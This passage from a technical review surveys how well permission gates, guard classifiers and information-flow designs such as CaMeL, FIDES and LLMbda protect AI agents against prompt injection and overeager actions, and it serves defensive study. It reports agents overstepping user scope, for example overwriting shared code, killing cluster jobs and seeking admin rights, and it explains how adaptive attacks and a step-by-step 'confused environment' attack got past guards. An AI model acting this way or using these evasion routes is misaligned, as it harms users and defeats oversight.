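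The results differ with a stronger agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The known attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence, and PIGuard lowered that to zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate to 8.2% overall and 13.2% in banking. Most of them still failed, probably in large part because of the model. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a large loss given that the model already resisted most known attacks.

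*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more decisions to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking application and no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The pattern mostly held with filters in place. A request to "pay the invoices that are due" lets the emails determine the payees and amounts, so the firm in the example would be towards the riskier end.

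Adaptive attacks succeed against agents that have no separate gate, so a gate would have many attacks to stop. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks on web agents succeeded 78.79% of the time on average. Some of the models could recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. That is a reason to use a separate check, even one that uses the same model as the agent.

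A gate that includes a language-model judge also failed under sustained attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker send it ten messages per round. The gate screened each message with fixed patterns and then with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 25 rounds, none of the protected versions of the chatbot had revealed all three secrets. The gate was the first defence to fail, at round 39, after about 390 messages. It failed suddenly after a long period of near-zero scores, much as DataSentinel did.

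In this experiment, the gate and four prompt-based defences each failed within 3,000 messages when used alone. Together, they leaked only fragments over 5,000 messages, and no complete secret. Layering them evidently made the attack much harder, although a longer campaign might still have succeeded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), by the developer of a detector, argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, because a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder to evade.

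In the other result, a simple program that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt allowed no leaks in 15,000 messages. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, conclude that code outside the model should enforce such limits. The result is a little weaker than it looks, because their scoring, like the program, searched for exact matches and would have missed a secret that the chatbot revealed in an altered form. The program also had a complete list of what it had to protect, and the firm has no such list of fraudulent invoices.

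Some developers now train their guards against an attacker that keeps adapting. *WARD* (2026) trains a guard for web agents by alternately finding texts that evade the guard and teaching it to catch them. The guard caught nearly all the attacks in four benchmarks that differ substantially from its training data, and it reduced attack success to 0% in a test of realistic deployments. Its developers also tested it against attacks aimed at the guard itself. DataSentinel was trained similarly and did well in its developers' own adaptive tests, so *WARD*'s figures need confirmation from independent attackers.

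## Records from a gate in daily use: Claude Code's auto mode

In daily use there is often no attacker, and the danger is that the agent goes further than its user wanted. Published measurements of Claude Code's auto mode cover both this danger and deliberate attacks. Anthropic produced or commissioned most of the favourable ones. Outside researchers got much worse results, mainly because they tested different situations.

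### Anthropic's launch figures

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages of auto mode's main classifier, the quick yes-or-no check and the slower review of whatever that check would block.

| Collection | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
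| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 4% of the data thefts and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. For a developer whose agent takes 200 such actions a day, this cuts wrong blocks from 17 a day to less than one. However, the gate misses between two and three times as many overeager actions, and about three times as many thefts, as the first stage alone would.

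Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 actions behind it came from real sessions in which an agent overstepped. But 17% of 52 is only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range leaves out some uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the cases. An action was included only if an employee had refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the 52 could not include an overeager action that nobody noticed.

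In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted apparent permission in the conversation too broadly. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared copy of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

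The hard part in these missed cases is deciding how far the user's consent extends. In the supplier mailbox, "sort out the overdue invoices" is real consent to make payments, but it may not cover a payment to an account the firm has never used. A guard that is better at spotting danger would not help much here. The small text classifiers fail for a different reason: they let an attack through because nothing in its wording looks dangerous.

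Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers it a large improvement for developers who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action themselves. The company advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

### Requests that leave the scope open

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode within two weeks of its launch, on requests where it is especially hard to tell what the user has consented to. The benchmark has 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open exactly which targets the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that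 went beyond what the user had authorized.

The classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions, which was part of the problem. These were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

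Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads, and do not think the figures contradict each other. That seems right, because a person had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as a mistake, whereas the benchmark's cases are deliberately ambiguous. Neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in an average session.

In November, a larger test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Codex has a comparable gate, Auto-review, where a separate agent decides whether an action may leave the sandbox that confines the main agent. The researchers recorded the actions each agent attempted and whether its gate approved them. They then added a sentence to each request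 stating what the agent could act on, and had the gates judge the same actions again.

| Gate | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

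With the original requests, none of the gates was clearly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. Claude Code's gate blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier under unchanged conditions, it missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another, so the figures are also unstable.

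The gates did badly mostly because they lacked the rule they were supposed to apply. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the user hadn't stated this limit, and the gate approved deleting someone else's.

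A stronger guard model can't make up for a missing rule. Codex's gate missed 82 of the 84 actions with a stronger model, compared with 77 with its usual one. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its classifier, Claude Code's gate missed only one of 24, because the model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

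Stating the scope also changed the agents' behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The gates therefore had nothing to catch, and much of the benefit came from telling the agent what it was allowed to do. Real users would leave things out, but Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were always complete and correct.

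Some errors remained even with a clear rule. Codex's gate rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 actions a low rating for authorisation. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

Other errors came from hiding tool results from the guard, as Anthropic does to keep hostile text away from it. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of hiding tool results by running the same checking procedure on nine models. When the scope was stated but tool results were hidden, the models approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when the results were included. None of the inputs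 contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure how much hiding tool results improves safety.

OpenAI's own figures for Auto-review are far better, as Anthropic's were for auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. In an illustrative 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review refused seven of the other 720, and only three of those refusals ended with the agent asking the user.

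### Human approval as the alternative

Anthropic defends auto mode mainly by comparing it with the people it replaces. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how people respond to dangerous requests.

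The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

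| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. In this study, requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Having a person click through requests as well added little protection, partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, but mainly because people missed so many.

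Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People might do much better if a gate rarely asked them anything, but the study did not test that.

The testers probably did worse than developers would on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. The test also favored the classifier, because an obviously dangerous command inserted into someone else's task is easier to judge than an overeager action that grows out of the task. Auto mode missed 11% of the inserted commands, compared with 17% of the overeager actions in March. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the study. The result is good evidence that auto mode stops blatant dangers better than a distracted person does, but it is little evidence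 of how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

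These percentages are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they can't show that it did, because they cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and one in 30 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.08% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look safer. Users also chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier tasks.

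Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. In the third, a user had asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to get full administrative control. These cases show that the gate catches some serious mistakes, but they don't show what share it catches.

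Anthropic also quotes a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode is useful. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because false positives alone could produce it. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Attacks that Anthropic commissioned

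Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic also brought in two outside companies to attack it. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

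Across both sets of attacks combined, misses fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes the attacks Anthropic used to make its improvements, so it may slightly overstate the new version's performance. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would have missed about 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). The improvement therefore seems real and seems to extend to unseen attacks. But Anthropic doesn't report that Apollo then designed new attacks against the strengthened version, which an adaptive test would require.

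Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test the mid-July versions of Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each per model and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Models | Setting | Attack success rate |
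|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models (average) | No gate | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is very little evidence of what the gate contributes, because the models resisted nearly every attempt without it. If the ungated average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, and auto mode could have prevented only those two.

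Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, explain why attack success rates hide this. An agent that ignores an injection never proposes the attacker's action, so the test counts the attack as a failure even if the gate would have allowed the action. The researchers instead submit such actions to the gate directly. In one banking task, the agent has to raise a standing order for rent, and the researchers also test whether the gate would let it redirect a different standing order to an attacker's account. They measured five defences this way, including auto mode, and found that neither the attack success rate nor the share of ordinary tasks completed predicted how much unneeded power a defence left the agent.

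The attacks were also poorly matched to the models, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. A determined attacker would optimise against the current model. Even for attacks of this kind, if each of the 72 scenarios counts once, a test with no successful attacks is still compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

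The same test is more informative about Codex, because many more attacks succeeded without the gate. Successes fell from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts when Auto-review replaced full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the reviewer. The results also don't show that Anthropic's gate is better than OpenAI's, because Claude with no gate did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before publication, which might change the results.

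OpenAI reported in April that Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections that delete or tamper with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because the harm wasn't serious enough, and that they often agreed with its decision. Their testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the researchers don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

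### An attack made of reasonable steps

On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default on most plans, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 running in that mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, which followed a report in The Register, the user only asked for a summary of a web page. The agent ran into obstacles and worked around them in a series of small steps, each defensible by itself, until the attacker's code was running on the user's computer.

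The agent refused to run a program that the site supplied. Rehberger had planned for that refusal, and the alternative the agent chose led to the hostile code.

Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and each worked three or four times. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, but the exact rate hardly matters for a worst-case test. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack, "but not comprehensive".

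In a few runs, Claude noticed that the computer was compromised and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026) points out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the classifier had allowed the program to start and then prevented Claude from stopping it. The classifier may have blocked the command because it doesn't see the tool results that revealed the problem. Without them, a command to kill a running program looks like a destructive action that the user never asked for.

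A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters, hyperpape, objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the files and responses around the agent turn an ordinary action into a harmful one. Auto mode's probe scans tool results for attempts to hijack the agent, so it may find nothing when there are no hostile instructions. A good score on a prompt-injection test doesn't show that an agent can resist this kind of attack either. But content from a stranger still ended up controlling the user's computer, which is what a gate is supposed to prevent.

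Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which replied that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic did not answer The Register's request for comment, and The Next Web found no public response. In the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the developer Crosley defends the reply as the correct way to think about auto mode. The reply is also consistent with Anthropic's August announcement, in which the company told users that the classifier does not eliminate risk and that they should still review high-stakes changes themselves. But Anthropic also reported there that no attack had succeeded in the commissioned test, which a reader could easily have taken as a stronger promise. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents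 in a sandbox with restricted network access.

Trajectory Labs' zero successes and Rehberger's success in most attempts can both be accurate, even though both tests included Opus 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of injections tuned to an older model, and current Claude models are very good at ignoring such text. Rehberger designed an attack for the system under test that didn't need the model to obey anything. Trajectory Labs' test estimates the average success rate of one kind of attack, while Rehberger's demonstration shows that at least one attack of another kind works. Anthropic paid for Trajectory Labs' test and chose what it would cover, while Rehberger seems to have had no connection with the company.

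The demonstration involved one researcher and 15 runs, but a larger experiment found the same weakness without an adaptive attacker. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool from the project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart. Willison's example of the malicious helper package raised much the same problem.

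With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a gate. Auto mode also blocked the main command in 3.9% of the safe twins. On a separate benchmark of 682 development tasks, where the harm was not always hidden in this way, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without a gate. Wu and colleagues used Claude Code's own program and rules, but the classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so the figures reflect auto mode's design and not Anthropic's models. The agent without a gate also ran in a different program, so its comparison with auto mode is rough.

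Their other comparison is better controlled, because they changed only what the guard model could read and kept the program, the agent and the guard model the same. The alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. The guard model then judges that record along with the user's request. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden harm, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the other benchmark. False alarms on the safe twins fell slightly, from 3.9% to 2.0%.

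A gate of this kind would have had more evidence in a case like Rehberger's, where hostile code contacted an outside server. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the trial run could write code that detects it and does nothing harmful until later, or could spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. They did not test the gate against such an attacker.

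## Proofs and benchmarks for architectural separation

A trial run gives a guard model better evidence, but the model still makes the decision, so an attacker can keep looking for content it misjudges. With architectural separation, ordinary code makes the decision based on where the data came from. The best-known designs split the agent's work between two models.

### Two models and a controller

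Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that plans and uses the tools but reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries values between them and performs the actions. In the supplier mailbox it could work like this:

1. The controller gives the firm's request to the privileged model.
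2. The privileged model asks for the week's emails. The controller fetches them, stores them as $EMAILS and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $EMAILS. The controller puts the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $SUMMARY.
4. The privileged model asks for the account number and amount on an invoice. The quarantined model extracts them, and the controller stores them as $ACCOUNT and $AMOUNT.
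5. The privileged model orders a payment of $AMOUNT to $ACCOUNT and asks the controller to show $SUMMARY to the user. The controller fills in the real values.

Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward the firm's records to an outsider. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only return text, and the controller never passes the text to the model with the tools. The email therefore can't add a forwarding step to the plan. Willison allows one exception, in which the controller may pass on the quarantined model's output after checking that it is on a fixed list of categories.

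The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. An injection can make the quarantined model return a different account number. The invoice may also contain a fraudster's number, so that the money goes to the wrong account even though the quarantined model has read the invoice correctly. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with pointing out this flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has altered the notes, the assistant follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

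The summary is unprotected too. An email could add a false claim that a supplier has changed banks and an instruction for staff to update the register. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't prevent misleading text, and that DeepMind's CaMeL design explicitly leaves this problem out of scope.

### Labels that follow each value

CaMeL deals with substituted values by recording where each value came from. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how each value carries a provenance label that lists its sources and who may read it. Just before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

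In the supplier mailbox, an account number extracted from an email inherits the email's untrusted label. A policy that requires a trusted payee would therefore enforce the rule that account numbers must come from the firm's register. If the plan would send money to an account number taken from an invoice, the interpreter can refuse the payment or ask the user to approve it.

Someone has to decide which arguments the policy protects. A sample rule in *CaMeLoT* allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. The firm in the example couldn't use that rule because its payment amounts come from untrusted invoices, so it could protect only the recipient.

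CaMeL checks its policies while a plan runs, so the plan may fail at its last step after much wasted work. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks many such policies before any tool runs. It treats the plan as a map of possible steps, searches it for paths that break a policy, and gives any it finds to the privileged model so the model can write a better plan.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels in an agent that chooses its actions one at a time. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if reading it would make the conversation less trusted, and the planner reads other results directly. For example, the planner might receive an email's date but only variable names for its subject and body. It can open a variable when it needs the contents, but the conversation and any tool calls the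 planner proposes afterwards then become untrusted.

When FIDES combines values, it combines their labels. The result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the combined label is

label(choice of f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ)

where ⊔ returns "untrusted" if either side is untrusted. The strictest policy allows a consequential call only if this label is "trusted". A looser policy for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but let the text include untrusted material, such as the results of a web search.

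Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none with the checks on. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were bound to be right for those attacks. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a firm would label its data correctly.

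The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work:

| Tasks completed with no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Hiding untrusted results in variables recovered only some of the task completion lost to the checks. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model at the time, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Better models won't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

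### Noninterference

Noninterference is the property that changing untrusted inputs cannot change trusted outcomes. Let r stand for everything trusted in the supplier mailbox, such as the firm's request and its register. Let e and e′ be any two sets of emails, and let T(r, e) be the trusted part of what the agent produces. Then noninterference means that

T(r, e) = T(r, e′) for every e and e′

If T includes the account number that the agent uses for a supplier, that number will stay the same even if an attacker rewrites every email. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so a theorem about a real agent compares probabilities. Each trusted outcome must be as likely with e as with e′.

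The formula covers every possible email, unlike an error rate. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the persistent searches that got past the gates would find no successful attack here.

But noninterference protects only what is in T, and the firm wants its emails to affect which invoices it pays and how much it pays. If T included every detail of every payment, the agent would have to make the same payments whatever invoices arrived. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for protecting secrets, and prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for FIDES. It prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message to an outsider, but not from revealing something through its choice of actions. If the agent wrote to a supplier only when the firm had more than £10,000 in the bank, the message would reveal something about the balance without mentioning it.

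*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) allows intended disclosures by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any secrets that they couldn't distinguish using the imaginary one. An assistant that is supposed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, although it violates noninterference. It fails if an injection makes it send a password reset code too.

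Dongol also proved, with a computer proof checker, that an agent meets this standard if code outside the model permanently removes every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. Under this rule, the firm's agent couldn't pay anyone after opening an email. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers leaked secrets but not unwanted actions, such as a fraudulent payment. As Dongol points out, a system that refused every call would also meet the standard, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

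### What a proof takes for granted

Proofs of this kind depend on four main assumptions, which a firm has to make true in its own system:

- The labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the designs they surveyed specified well enough how to assign them. They also report that FIDES, in its deployed form, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A programmer who connected a new mailbox and forgot the label would give every sender the firm's own authority.
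- The tracking is complete. Dongol's theorems require every tool call and every untrusted read to go through the monitoring code. This fails if the agent has a browser outside the monitor's control, or if its memory carries text from one session to the next.
- The enforcing code is sound. This includes the interpreter, the policies and whatever software they run on.
- Trusted sources stay trustworthy. Dongol's example is a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, which the agent must not treat as trusted. The firm's register would stop deserving its label if staff updated it from emailed notices without checking them.

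A firm can check these assumptions without predicting what an attacker will write, which is an advantage over a gate. But there is a lot to check, and one missed connection can invalidate the guarantee.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues reduced the amount of enforcement code that users must trust. Their LLMbda calculus (2026) is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. Once untrusted text enters a conversation, all the model's later replies there are labeled untrusted. A program can open a separate conversation or clear an old one, so a developer can write the dual-LLM pattern as an ordinary program and adapt it to the task.

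The researchers proved noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. They checked the proofs with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model is also written in Lean, and they proved that it follows the rules the theorems describe. They believe it is the first such agent software with machine-checked security theorems.

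The proof compares ordinary runs with an artificial run that replaces any computation involving untrusted data with an empty placeholder. Two artificial runs that start with different emails behave identically, because they skip everything that could differ. The artificial run produces each trusted outcome at least as often as the ordinary run does, so its probabilities are upper limits for the ordinary runs on both emails. The probabilities of trusted outcomes in those ordinary runs can therefore differ only because some runs never finish.

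Hostile emails can still stop a run, for example by triggering a policy check. If a share d₁ of runs with one set of emails doesn't finish, and a share d₂ with the other, then

distance between the trusted outcomes ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

where the distance is half the sum of the differences in probability. With shares of 2% and 4%, it is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, it is zero.

### LLMbda on the banking tasks

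Garby and colleagues also built Randori, an agent written in the language, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori writes and corrects its plan using made-up data, then runs the finished plan on the real data. Error messages caused by an attacker's text therefore never reach the model that writes the plan.

The test paired 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times on each of three models, making 1,296 runs. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan had relabelled the file's contents as trusted, a step called endorsement, because it couldn't have done the task otherwise. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment. The real and false requests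 came from the same source, so labels couldn't distinguish them.

The total includes many easy cases. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call, such as a payment tool during a task that only summarised transactions. On the other 47 pairs, attacks succeeded in two of 423 runs. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, so the evidence of security against an adaptive attacker comes from the theorem, not this score.

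For comparison, the researchers ran CaMeL on two of the same models, with and without its policy checks:

| Banking tasks completed with no attack | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75% | 65% |
| Randori, checks on, no endorsement | Not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori with its checks on was about as useful as CaMeL with its checks off. Turning on CaMeL's checks nearly halved its usefulness, but CaMeL then blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With only 16 tasks, each usefulness figure is uncertain by roughly 20 points or more in either direction. Randori also uses only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planner endorse untrusted values. Some of its lead therefore comes from these looser rules, so a better design can explain at most part of it.

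CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. That result covers all four applications, and banking is unusually hard for separation. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of banking tasks, but only 5% of workspace tasks, as requiring the agent to look at data before it can choose its actions. The loss from strict separation can be even larger when an agent works from screenshots. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* reports that a version of CaMeL for that setting completed 18.5% of the tasks in one benchmark.

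The reruns also qualify the claim that two models are enough to protect the choice of actions. In two runs without policy checks, the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a plan that matched each instruction to a tool. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the tools, even though the privileged model never read it.

### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

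Garby and colleagues found several places in CaMeL's code where labels went missing. In one case, a program changes a value only when some secret condition holds, so leaving the value unchanged also reveals something about the secret. CaMeL updated the label only when the change happened, so an unchanged value could still count as public. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda has a rule that stops a program before it can leak a secret in this way.

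Another gap was in how CaMeL retries failed runs, which it does outside the interpreter in an ordinary loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked a run may depend on a secret, so each outcome can reveal a little about the secret, and enough repetitions could reveal all of it. CaMeL's developers censored error messages to limit this leak, but didn't prove that this was enough. In a third case, untrusted values became trusted when a program inserted them into longer text.

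CaMeL's developers had demonstrated two other leaks in their own system and called formal proof a "crucial direction" for further work. But CaMeL passed the banking benchmark perfectly with its checks on, so the benchmark revealed none of these gaps. AgentDojo's attacks are designed to mislead a model, and they rarely test whether an interpreter handles labels correctly. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the tracking has no gaps, particularly where tracked code meets ordinary software.

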